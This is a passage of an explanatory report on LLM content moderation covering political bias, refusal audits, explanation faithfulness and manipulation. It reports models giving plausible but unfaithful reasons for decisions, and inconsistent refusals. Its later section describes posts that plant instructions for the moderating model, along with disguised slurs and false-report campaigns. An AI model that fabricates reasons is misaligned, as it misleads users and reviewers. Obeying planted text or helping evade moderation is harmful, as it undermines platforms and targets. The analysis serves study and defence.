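The method has found gaps that don't show up in ordinary accuracy scores. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports a test of four LLMs on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven protected groups, such as women. All four models scored above 95 percent on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless ones. But two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In 22 of the 30 templates that one model missed, its explanation recast the statement as personal dislike or an attack on an individual.

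That test did not involve parties. Fasching and Lelkes's template sentences included political groups, but the general-purpose models had no written rule to apply. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) placed the names of 1,319 politicians in 450 political sentences and asked models whether each sentence was favourable to the person named. The answer sometimes changed with the name, although it should not have. A moderator enforcing a rule against personal attacks has to make a similar judgement, though the models were not asked to decide whether to remove anything.

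### Giving the moderator a political persona

Other experiments keep the post the same and change the moderator. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) started with 200,000 short descriptions of imaginary people. They had six models take the Political Compass Test as each person, then judge posts as the personas with the most extreme results.

Political personas hardly affected accuracy on 10,000 general examples. Llama 3.1 70B was right 78.0 percent of the time without a persona and 78.3 percent with one. But it flagged 36.7 percent of the texts with a libertarian-left persona and 31.5 percent with an authoritarian-right one.

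The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of them hateful according to the dataset's labels. They compared left-wing and right-wing personas with an odds ratio:

> odds = share flagged ÷ share not flagged
>
> odds ratio = odds for left-wing personas ÷ odds for right-wing personas

Llama 3.1 70B flagged 69.6% of attacks on liberals with left-wing personas and 51.0% with right-wing ones, so the odds of flagging were about 2.2 times as high with left-wing personas.

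| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 70B, left-wing personas (% flagged) | Llama 3.1 70B, right-wing personas (% flagged) | Odds ratio, Llama 3.1 70B | Odds ratio, Qwen2.5 32B | Odds ratio, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6 | 51.0 | 2.19 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Communists | 68.8 | 55.0 | 1.78 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
| Democrats | 64.9 | 49.0 | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2 | 41.4 | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
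| Right-wingers | 63.1 | 75.9 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Republicans | 55.5 | 68.0 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| Conservatives | 53.9 | 61.6 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.77 |

The two larger models were more likely to flag hateful posts about a side when their persona belonged to it. The smallest model flagged more posts about every group when given a left-wing persona. These effects are large, but the personas were deliberately extreme and the models are now old. Because all the posts were hateful, the experiment could not show whether a persona would make a model wrongly flag the other side's legitimate arguments. The posts about each group also differed, so the table does not show how the models treat the two parties without a persona. The results do suggest that starting a moderation prompt with "You are a proud progressive" or "You are a proud conservative" may change the decisions as well as the tone.

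An earlier experiment found almost no effect. Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025), in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, had one small model judge 1,000 memes from each of two collections while playing 60 personas. On one collection, the average kappa was 0.863 between personas from the same political quadrant and 0.851 between personas from different quadrants. The researchers then explicitly labelled 40 personas as left-wing or right-wing. Agreement between the two sides was still 0.875 on that collection. On the other, it was 0.807, compared with about 0.85 within each side. The two experiments may conflict because the earlier one used a weaker model and did not single out attacks on political groups.

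Debevc and colleagues also tried personas, which greatly changed the questionnaire results. On an economic scale from −10 to +10, one Gemma model moved from −2.7 to +6.9 as a free-market advocate and to −7.4 as a Marxist. In hate speech detection, the average probability of a "hate" verdict had a standard deviation of at most 0.13 across personas and their wordings. The researchers call this modest, but a shift of that size could change many decisions on borderline posts. The average also covers ten target groups, none of them political parties, so it would not show whether a persona was stricter about attacks on one group and more lenient about attacks on another.

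Telling a model to be a centrist may not help. The same models were most accurate with no political role when they judged whether texts were favourable to 30 topics, such as voter identification and trade unions. Ideological personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, and a centrist persona lowered it by about 3.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

Moderators often see who wrote a post, and a well-known name reveals a political side. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked four older models to judge 3,547 statements by Republicans and Democrats as true or false, with and without telling them the speaker's party. Platforms that act against misinformation make similar judgements.

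Adding the speaker's party raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.7 to 69.6 percent and lowered GPT-3.5's from 64.5 to 59.7 percent. GPT-3.5 lost about 7 points on Republican statements but less than 2 on Democratic ones. Llama 2's accuracy on Democratic statements appeared to rise from 48 to 74 percent, but with the party attached it answered only about 23 of the 1,440 statements, too few to mean much. The researchers gave each speaker's real party, so they did not compare the same statement attributed to each party.

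*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models playing Spanish voters rated the same posts under the names of the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Except on corruption, posts lost support under a rival's name but lost little or none under the name of the leader closest to the voter's own views. The name of Santiago Abascal, who leads the right-wing party Vox, reduced support the most overall. Human voters react to names in much the same way, so the models may have been portraying voters accurately. The experiment measured support for a message, and a model could rate a post poorly without removing it.

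Naming an author's country can also change a model's judgement. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which four AI systems rated their agreement with political statements attributed to different sources. In one example, discussed in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to zero when the stated author was "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position.

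A platform could prevent such effects by hiding the author's identity from the model, but this would also hide information that a fair decision may require, such as whether the author of a post with a reclaimed slur belongs to the group the slur targets.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that X's published code lets the company use its language model, Grok, to label each post as left, right or neutral. The code supports X's claim that the label does not affect ranking. It can also log how many posts of each kind a user sees, but this is off by default. The code does not show how X might use the counts, or which of Grok's other labels affect filtering in practice.

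### What models refuse to write

Several large audits examine what political material models refuse to produce. The best known is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 the Board sent seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places to ten models from six companies. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

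The models refused 34 percent of requests for a critical protest flyer or satirical poem about places with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent for permissive places. The Board sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the person asking. It calls the possible result "censorship-by-proxy", in which a government's limits on speech reach people outside its territory through a model.

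Other requests showed no such gap. The models declined to give a political opinion 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries, and they refused nearly all requests that involved violence. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones, but often because of the danger to protesters, so these opinions are poor evidence that the models sympathize with repressive governments.

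Some refusals cited rules that the model did not apply consistently. A Claude Sonnet model fulfilled all five requests for a flyer against Donald Trump but declined all five for one against Xi Jinping, in one case because it would not criticise "any other political leader". GPT-5.2 refused 23 percent of requests for one group of countries and 24 percent for the other. The results for individual models call for caution, because the report's text says that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, while one of its tables lists refusals by that model.

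The Board could not determine whether training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions caused the gap. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong speech protections, so local law cannot fully explain the gap.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, sent 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages from 12 locations to 15 models and collected more than 700,000 replies. They counted outright refusals as hard moderation, and evasive, partial or misleading answers as soft moderation. The rate of soft moderation was 14.3 percent in German and 24.9 percent in Zulu. Moderation of political content varied most by location. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, moderated German political statements at a rate 45 percent higher when the query came from India than from Germany.

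In the audit of Wikipedia articles described earlier, Dai and colleagues covered 421 social issues and found overall refusal rates of only 1.2 to 3.9 percent. As expected, DeepSeek refused topics that are sensitive in China much more often than OpenAI's models did. The unannounced changes on Israel and abortion show that refusals can shift sharply on one political subject even when the average rate is low. GPT-5's refusals were about medication abortion and appeared at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill on mailed abortion pills, though the timing alone does not prove a connection.

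None of this directly measures how models moderate users' posts. A model that declines to write a flyer against the king of Thailand is acting as an author, and its maker may have trained it to stay out of politics. If a user posts the same flyer, a model moderating for the platform judges someone else's words against a written rule, and may well answer KEEP. A direct test would give the models finished flyers about each leader and ask whether the flyers break the rule. The location effects may not carry over either, since a platform can send every post to the model from its own servers.

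A model may refuse to process a post. When Microsoft's filter blocked prompts, Chou and colleagues counted them as violations. A platform that did the same could remove political posts because of the vendor's restrictions instead of its own rules.

### Two disputes in autumn 2026

Wallace describes two disputes over Meta's platforms that brought accusations of political bias in October 2026, each during an election campaign.

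On 10 October, the campaign of Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. In that petition and later filings, the campaign alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also showed that automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about Bolsonaro. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions Bolsonaro's did not.

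The court ordered Meta on 15 October to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later, the court found Meta's response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures, including a human review within two hours whenever software restricted either campaign's advertising account. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said it had also suffered unfair treatment.

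Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had still not fully complied, in part because it had not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. They argued that the tool's errors differed by candidate, which undermined Meta's technical explanation. Federal prosecutors, who had opened a separate inquiry into account takedowns, filed a civil suit on 21 October. Lula won the runoff four days later with 51.8 percent of valid votes. As of 3 November, the electoral court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

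In the American case, Instagram suspended the account of the protest coalition No Kings for around 90 minutes on 17 October, during the coalition's national day of action to encourage early voting. The suspension began at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, when the events were at their height, and administrators could not get back into the account for several hours. The coalition also said that people had reported trouble seeing its hashtag and posts about early voting.

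Meta's spokesman Andy Stone first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security systems had wrongly acted against the account after detecting a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, reading profiles and posts in bursts. If that is correct, an automated security system made the mistake, not the language model.

Neither case shows that a language model moderated with political bias. The Brazilian complaint combined translation errors with restrictions on sharing and accounts, and the public record does not identify the software behind each restriction. Candidates can also face different errors because they post different things or attract different audiences. The court would need Meta's logs of every restriction on both campaigns, and a test of the same systems on matched posts, to tell bias from accident. Meta's explanation would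 not make the outcome fair even if it were true, because a technical error can harm one candidate more than the other.

### Is any rule neutral?

American conservatives have long complained that platforms use rules on hate speech and misinformation to suppress their views on subjects such as immigration and gender. The disputed Texas and Florida laws grew out of that complaint. Some research supports a similar concern about language models. Larger models tend to lean left on questionnaires, models given left-wing personas often flag more, and Abascal's name drew the heaviest penalty. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, dismisses that premise as speculative but considers the refusals documented by the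 Oversight Board a real problem.

Progressives more often complain that platforms remove minorities' posts about abuse but leave up the abuse itself. Dai and colleagues cite research in which marginalised users reported this, and other work on harassment that drives such users off platforms. On this view, a moderator that removes less does not necessarily protect more speech.

Both complaints can be true of the same system. A model that reacts too strongly to words about race could remove a conservative's argument for lower immigration as well as an immigrant's account of being insulted.

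Some critics argue that no rule can be neutral, because choosing what to prohibit is already a political decision. Many progressives regard calling a transgender woman a man as harassment, while many conservatives regard it as a statement of fact, so a network takes a side whether it bans this or allows it. The political centre also depends on the country and the period, as Debevc and colleagues point out about their questionnaire.

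This argument is persuasive about which rules a platform chooses, but it does not justify enforcing them unequally. A judge can apply a law passed by one party evenly to members of both parties, and a model can do the same with a platform's policy. Users who dislike the policy can argue with the people who wrote it, provided that the model is applying that policy and not its own bias.

Before testing whether a model treats equivalent posts equally, someone must decide which posts are equivalent, and that choice can itself be political. A progressive may say that an insult does more harm to a group that faces violence, so replacing that group with a more secure one does not produce an equivalent post. A conservative may reply that this standard gives some citizens less protection than others. The platform has to settle this in its written rule, so that testers know which posts count as equivalent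 and users can see whom the platform has chosen to protect.

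## Do their explanations tell users the real reason?

Users can correct a post or contest its removal only if they know why it was removed. Appeal reviewers must be able to check the stated reason against the post and the rule. Researchers and regulators need records of many decisions, because a single explanation cannot show how the system treats people in general.

A language model can write a detailed reason for each decision in seconds, far faster than human moderators could, but it can just as easily write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

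### Three notices for one post

Suppose the network wrongly removes the bus post under clause 4.2 of the invented policy. The author might receive any of these notices:

> We removed your post because it doesn't follow our rules.

> We removed your post under Rule 4.2, which bans slurs that attack a person or group.

> We removed your post under Rule 4.2. It contains the word "[slur]". The exception in Rule 4.3 for quoting a slur does not apply, because you repeat the word without condemning it.

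An LLM that had read the post and the policy could have written the last one. The table compares all three with the statement of reasons that European law requires.

| Required element | "Doesn't follow our rules" | Rule cited | LLM's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform did | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The facts it relied on | No | No | Yes |
| Any use of automation | No | No | No |
| The rule, and why the post breaks it | No | Rule only | Yes |
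| How to challenge the decision | No | No | No |

A platform can use standard sentences for the automation and appeal details, which are the same whatever the post says. An LLM adds the most by explaining the facts and how the rule applies to the specific post. The author can see at once that the LLM's reason is mistaken, because her post ends with "Shame on all of us", and she can quote that sentence in an appeal. If she had received only the rule, she would have to guess whether anyone had considered the exception.

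### Plausible and faithful reasons

*X-MuTeST* (2026), a benchmark for explaining hate speech detection, distinguishes between how believable an explanation is (plausibility) and how well it reflects the way the model reached its decision (faithfulness).

The LLM's notice about the bus post is wrong, but it could still be faithful. Perhaps the model checked for condemnation and missed it in the last sentence. In that case the notice reveals the error, and the platform can correct it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) illustrates this with an invented record of an automated decision about a medical trial. The system applied a rule for changes made after a trial begins to a change made beforehand. The record truthfully listed the rule and the dates, so a reader could find the mistake by reapplying the rule.

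The notice could also be unfaithful. The model may have based its decision on the slur alone and then cited clause 4.3 because the prompt asked for a reason. The author would waste her appeal arguing about condemnation, and the platform would try to fix the wrong problem.

The order in which a model writes its answer affects this risk. The invented prompt asks for the decision before the reason, so a model that has already written REMOVE cannot have used the sentence that follows to reach that decision. If the prompt asks for the reasoning first, the reasoning can influence the decision, though it may not. Similarly, as Brandes explains, American courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later.

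### Testing whether a reason is faithful

To test an explanation, a researcher changes the factor it cites, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. Because a model can give different answers to the same post, each version needs many runs. An invented test of the bus post might produce these results:

| Version of the post | Removals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| "A [slur]" becomes "a name" | 4 |
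| Added sentence: "Nobody should ever use that word." | 88 |
| Same text under a different author's name | 61 |

> effect of a factor = removal rate for the original − removal rate after the change

The slur changes the removal rate by 86 percentage points, so the notice was right to mention it. The notice also said that the missing condemnation decided the case, but that was not the real reason. Clear condemnation lowers the removal rate by only 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The author's name, which the notice never mentions, changes the rate by 29 points. A tester therefore has to vary the factors an explanation leaves out as well as those it cites.

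*X-MuTeST* tests explanations with two standard measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the tester deletes the words the explanation cites. Sufficiency shows how much of the original confidence remains when the tester keeps only those words. Both can mislead, because deleting words may leave a sentence that nobody would write. And if a post breaks two rules, removing one violation leaves the decision unchanged even though the model relied on it.

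Users cannot run these tests because they have no access to the platform's model and prompt. They also cannot judge from the notice alone whether an explanation is faithful. Brandes altered a truthful record of a labelling dispute to show a dissenting vote as agreement, and the false version passed all four of the study's automatic checks. Only a comparison with someone else's log would have revealed the change.

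### How faithful are models' reasons?

Much of the direct evidence comes from tasks other than moderation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested three LLMs on two sets of questions and compared the concepts that most influenced a model's answers with those it mentioned in its explanations. Some explanations were plausible but unfaithful, and the paper warns that these can make users overconfident in a model's decisions.

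Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs provides evidence from moderation. When they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models changed their justifications more than their decisions. This suggests the models partly fitted their reasons to the policy's wording. It is not proof, because a model that had already decided correctly should keep its decision and might reasonably use the new terms to defend it. But the models often disagreed with community members, so many of their decisions needed to change.

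The test by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because the models often gave the same answer under two rules that required different answers. If a model would have removed a post under either rule, a notice that cites one of those rules is unlikely to give the real reason.

People can judge an explanation's plausibility much more easily. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated LLM explanations of why a text was hate speech. English and French explanations averaged around 4 out of 5 or higher for both content and fluency, while Greek ones scored lower. When the system had misclassified a text, its explanation scored lower for content but remained acceptably fluent. Annotators also said some explanations exaggerated a text's toxicity. They could compare each explanation with the text, but a user who can no longer open the post may find errors in a fluent notice harder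 to spot.

Huang proposes that an LLM explain decisions a classifier or a person has already made, but this increases the risk that the stated reason is not the real one. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) calls this danger "explanation washing" and says that systems with several stages make it worse.

### What OpenAI says about its model's reasoning

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it said developers could review the model's reasoning to understand how it reaches its decisions. But OpenAI's technical report from the same day, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret.

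OpenAI deliberately did not train the reasoning itself. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could teach it to write acceptable text without changing how it decides. Untrained reasoning may therefore be more useful to developers looking for errors, but it also means a platform should not copy the reasoning straight into a notice. Newer models do more of their work without visible reasoning, which leaves developers less to inspect.

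### True reasons that do not help

A true reason may not be enough for a user to fix a post. Suppose the bus post also included the abusive passenger's phone number, which breaks a separate rule on personal information. The notice mentions only the slur, so the author masks it and posts again, and the network removes the new version because of the phone number.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how often LLMs give a correct but incomplete reason when they explain refusals under fixed rules, such as those for food assistance and public housing. In one example, a family was disqualified from public housing both because it had too many assets and because it owned a suitable home. The model mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced them and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

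The experiment collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. Because the rules were computer code, Arunkumar could calculate exactly whether changing the facts an explanation cited could reverse the decision. Among refusals with several possible grounds, 17,859 explanations stated at least one ground completely, but for 37 percent of these, changing the cited facts would still not have led to approval. The leading commercial models did much better, offering a way to reverse the decision in 92 to 99 percent of such cases. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped all the downloadable models that had room to improve.

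Arunkumar also had LLMs check the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the LLMs approved nearly all of them. A strong model caught the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A platform that uses one model to check another's notices should therefore ask the checking model whether the user could fix the post by following the notice.

Moderation rules are less exact than the rules in this experiment, and a model may not find every violation. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once, the larger version judged a text correctly under all of them only 46.3 percent of the time, though this was a strict test because a single mistake counted as a failure. A notice that claimed to list every broken rule would still often omit one or include one the user had not broken.

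### Do explanations change how users feel and behave?

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, reviews research on explanations from before LLM-written notices. That research found that users who knew a platform's guidelines, or who received a reason for a removal, were more likely to consider the decision fair. Explanations from bots guided users' later behaviour about as well as those from human moderators.

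The result for bots is encouraging for automated notices, but a change in behaviour is a benefit only if the explanation is right. If a false notice leads the author of the bus post to believe that she must never quote a slur, she may stop reporting abuse she witnesses. The platform would then record fewer removals and might count this as a success. If the notice also persuades her that the removal was fair, she will not appeal.

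### Do explanations make reviewers accept mistakes?

A human reviewer who sees an LLM's decision and reason is supposed to catch its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. One analysis of earlier studies found that AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which people believed long, plausible explanations without examining them closely.

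Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants could see that its assessments of the photographs and the car's specifications agreed. They followed the advice more often, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Moderation software could have the same effect if it shows a reviewer that a classifier and an LLM both flagged a post, especially if the two systems share a bias.

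In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to moderation with 450 people in Germany. Participants looked through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to report the illegal ones under the correct provision of German law. One group had no AI help. A second saw a single provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. The AI advice was right on one illegal post and deliberately wrong on the other.

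| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The balanced arguments greatly reduced the damage from bad advice. Mistakes that were close to the right answer misled people most, which is worrying because a capable model's errors are likely to be of that kind. If *e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the two designs produce equal accuracy when:

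> 86.7(1 − *e*) + 46*e* = 82(1 − *e*) + 74*e*
>
> *e* ≈ 14 percent

On these figures, a single suggestion gives slightly better results overall than balanced arguments if the AI is wrong in fewer than about one case in seven. This threshold is very uncertain, because the difference between them when the AI was right could be due to chance. But a human reviewer matters most to the people whose cases the AI gets wrong, and balanced arguments gave far better results in those cases.

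The experiment did not show whether the arguments themselves helped or whether people benefited from having no answer highlighted in advance. Neither kind of help improved the reasons participants wrote for their reports. When the AI's suggestion was too broad, more than 80 percent of people in both groups still chose a severe penalty such as removal. The participants were ordinary internet users. Professional moderators might be more sceptical, or less sceptical after hundreds of cases in a day.

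### What Europe's public database shows

Each notice goes to one user, so it reveals little about the system as a whole. The EU's main attempt to address this is the DSA Transparency Database, to which online platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) describes the database's 35-field format. The database leaves out the posts themselves for privacy reasons.

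One field records whether software detected the content, and another records whether the decision was automated. Researchers can therefore compare how much automation platforms report. But, like Article 17, the fields do not distinguish language models from older software. A rise in a platform's automated decisions could come from replacing reviewers with an LLM or from adding a new word filter.

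The explanations are less informative than the number of fields suggests. Ranucci and colleagues cite research that found many of them formulaic and machine-generated, and a study in which nearly half the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the minimum category. TikTok reported almost 350 times as many actions per user as X, but the depth of their reasons did not differ to the same degree.

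The categories also encourage vague answers. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other violations of their terms. Its subcategories cover nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories such as the protection of minors. The catch-all almost always applies, since nearly every decision enforces a platform's own terms.

Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 services, including Reddit, Pinterest and Twitch. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no second person checked them independently. Of the 25 statements, 18 lacked a written explanation of why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. The one statement that passed the stricter reading concerned a browser extension, which the service had removed for requesting two named permissions that it did not use. That short reason gave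 the developer something to check and fix. Another platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

The sample is small and 23 of the statements came from a single day, so they cannot represent the whole database. None of the statements explained how to appeal, but the database has no field for that, and the notices sent to users may have explained it. The entries do show that a platform can fill in the form without explaining its decision. If the bus post appeared in the database, a researcher might learn that the network had removed it automatically under its own terms, but not that the post quoted a slur to condemn it.

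### Published prompts and test results

A platform could reveal much more by publishing its moderation prompt. Users could then see whether the exemption for quoted slurs was in the model's instructions as well as in the public rules. If the platform also named the exact version of a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, researchers could run the same prompt on their own posts and test whether the model's stated reasons were the real ones. If only a vendor could run the model, researchers would need the vendor to permit the tests and keep the same version available. Publishing the full prompt and model version could also help people evade the rules.

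Public instructions do not explain each decision, and a model such as ShieldGemma gives no reasons. Chance and Chang argue that visible policies let people correct a system's failures, but that better definitions cannot replace judgment about context.

Test results would show how well the instructions work. After Meta announced its new enforcement systems, Aswad and the other co-chairs of its Oversight Board welcomed the prospect of better explanations for users. But they also urged the company to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, so that the public could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

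The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, examined Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok before the American elections of November 2026. ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) concludes that platforms have disclosed little about how their AI features work, how the companies test them or how far the features have replaced human oversight. The finding covers chatbots and image generators as well as moderation, so it does not show how much platforms disclose about moderation models alone.

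American researchers have little or no access to these systems, and any access they get depends on the companies' goodwill. ISD points out that the DSA gives approved researchers a legal right to data in the EU, but Ranucci and colleagues note that this access has not been reliable.

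## Can they be manipulated?

Spammers and harassers, like researchers, want to know how moderation models work. Anyone who learns to steer a model is held to different rules from everyone else, so manipulation is a problem of fairness as well as security. If a harasser disguises a slur and the model misses it, the abuse stays up, while the bus post may be removed because its writer spelled out the same word to condemn it.

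People can try to steer a moderation model in four main ways:

- They disguise forbidden content so that readers still understand it but the model does not.
- They include text in a post that the model takes as an instruction instead of as something to judge.
- They organise false reports against someone who has broken no rule.
- They make persuasive but false claims in an appeal.

Human moderators have always had to deal with disguised content, false reports and dishonest appeals. Posts that give the moderator instructions became a serious threat only when language models began moderating.

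### Rules and evidence in the same medium

An LLM follows instructions, and it receives the policy and the post together as ordinary text. It is supposed to take instructions only from the policy and treat the post as evidence, but because both are the same kind of text, a user may be able to write a post that the model treats as part of the policy. A classifier can't follow instructions, so it scores a sentence addressed to the moderator like any other text.

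Developers try to prevent this by marking where the post begins and ends. Model makers also train their models to rank instructions by source. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* explains that the maker's instructions come first, then those of the developers who build on the model, then those of its users. A post should not be able to override any of them. However, training only makes a model tend to respect this order, and the paper argues that written instructions alone cannot guarantee how a model will behave. It bases this argument on other research and does not measure how often such attacks succeed against a working moderation system.

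The ranking also places the platform's policy below the model maker's instructions, so if the two conflict, the model is supposed to follow the maker's instructions.

The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the model controls. If the surrounding software accepts only REMOVE, KEEP or ESCALATE, the instruction can at worst produce the wrong decision on that post. If the model can also suspend accounts or send messages, the instruction could harm other people. Platforms can't just block every post that resembles an instruction, because some users have innocent reasons to write one. A teacher, for example, might include one in a post warning students about this problem.

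### Spelling, slang and coded language

Many people write in unusual ways without trying to hide anything. The person who wrote the bus post might replace two letters of the slur with asterisks out of courtesy, and a fair moderator would treat that version like the original.

Models handle mild variation in English well. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) found that language models could reliably match non-standard spellings to the standard ones. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), slang barely affected the F1 scores of two older classifiers, and heavy use of abbreviations lowered them by less than a point. But stray characters lowered one classifier's score from about 97 to 81 percent.

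Typos may matter more when a rule is complicated. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos lowered the performance of every model tested, and lowered it more on tasks that required reasoning than on simple classification. If moderation follows the same pattern, a model may still recognise a misspelled insult but have more trouble working out whether an exemption applies.

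Larger effects appear when the writing itself looks different. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on Chinese posts before and after replacing some characters with visually similar forms. Two people who saw the altered characters without any context identified the originals 99 percent of the time. The models did worse:

| Effect of the altered characters | Result |
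|---|---|
| Share of harmful posts missed | Up 6.1 percentage points |
| Share of other posts wrongly flagged | Up 4.7 percentage points |
| Overall accuracy | Down 5.0 percentage points |
| Correct decisions that stayed correct | 75.7 percent |

When the writing was altered, the models got almost a quarter of their previously correct decisions wrong, but their accuracy fell by only five points because many wrong decisions became right. The alterations therefore made the models erratic as well as easier to evade, and the rise in false alarms would hurt people who write unusually for innocent reasons. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The correct answers are also debatable, since the two people who checked each label initially agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.33).

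Coded language, in which a harmless word stands for something else, is harder for models. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested whether models could detect it in real Chinese reviews. The model that caught the most coded reviews also raised more false alarms.

But people who disguise a message to evade moderation must keep it understandable, or it cannot spread. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, altered 20 false statements about COVID-19 to different degrees and gave them to seven models. As the wording moved further from the original, the models detected less of the misinformation but also recovered less of the meaning. In detailed results for one model, misspelled statements were still mostly detectable. The experiment was small, and because it used models in place of human readers, it may underestimate how well a group with its own code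 can understand messages that a moderator cannot.

Platforms can reduce the problem by converting text to a standard form before the model reads it. *Baszta* (2026) tried this with a Polish safety classifier. Six kinds of altered text changed an average of 8.7 percent of its predictions, and cleaning the text first reduced that to 3.0 percent. The researchers tested only alterations they could generate themselves, and a determined opponent would look for others.

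### False reports

A false report can work even if the model ignores what the reporter says. On a platform that reviews mainly the posts that users report, the report decides who gets reviewed, and every review carries some risk of error. In the Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues, the best model wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of safe posts. For a user with *n* harmless posts under review:

> chance of at least one wrongful flag = 1 − (1 − 0.015)<sup>*n*</sup>
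>
> 5 posts reviewed: 7 percent
>
> 200 posts reviewed: 95 percent

Both users face the same error rate per post, but the one whose opponents report everything she writes will almost certainly have a post wrongly removed. If several flags lead to a suspension, she may lose her account as well. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster, so a reporting campaign is most dangerous to someone whose dialect or subject the model already misclassifies.

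The number of reports can also mislead if the platform passes it to the model or uses it to set priorities. A hundred reports may come from users honestly flagging a threat that needs quick attention, or from a group coordinating against the post's author. A platform could use reports to decide which posts to review first but hide the number of reports from the model that judges the posts. People targeted this way would still face more reviews than other users, so the platform would also need to look for groups of accounts that repeatedly make false reports.

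An attacker can also frame someone by taking over their account. Constantin describes how hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Meta says older tools were responsible for the bans that the New York Times raised with it, but a language model that saw only the posts could not identify who wrote them either.

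### Do models give in to confident users?

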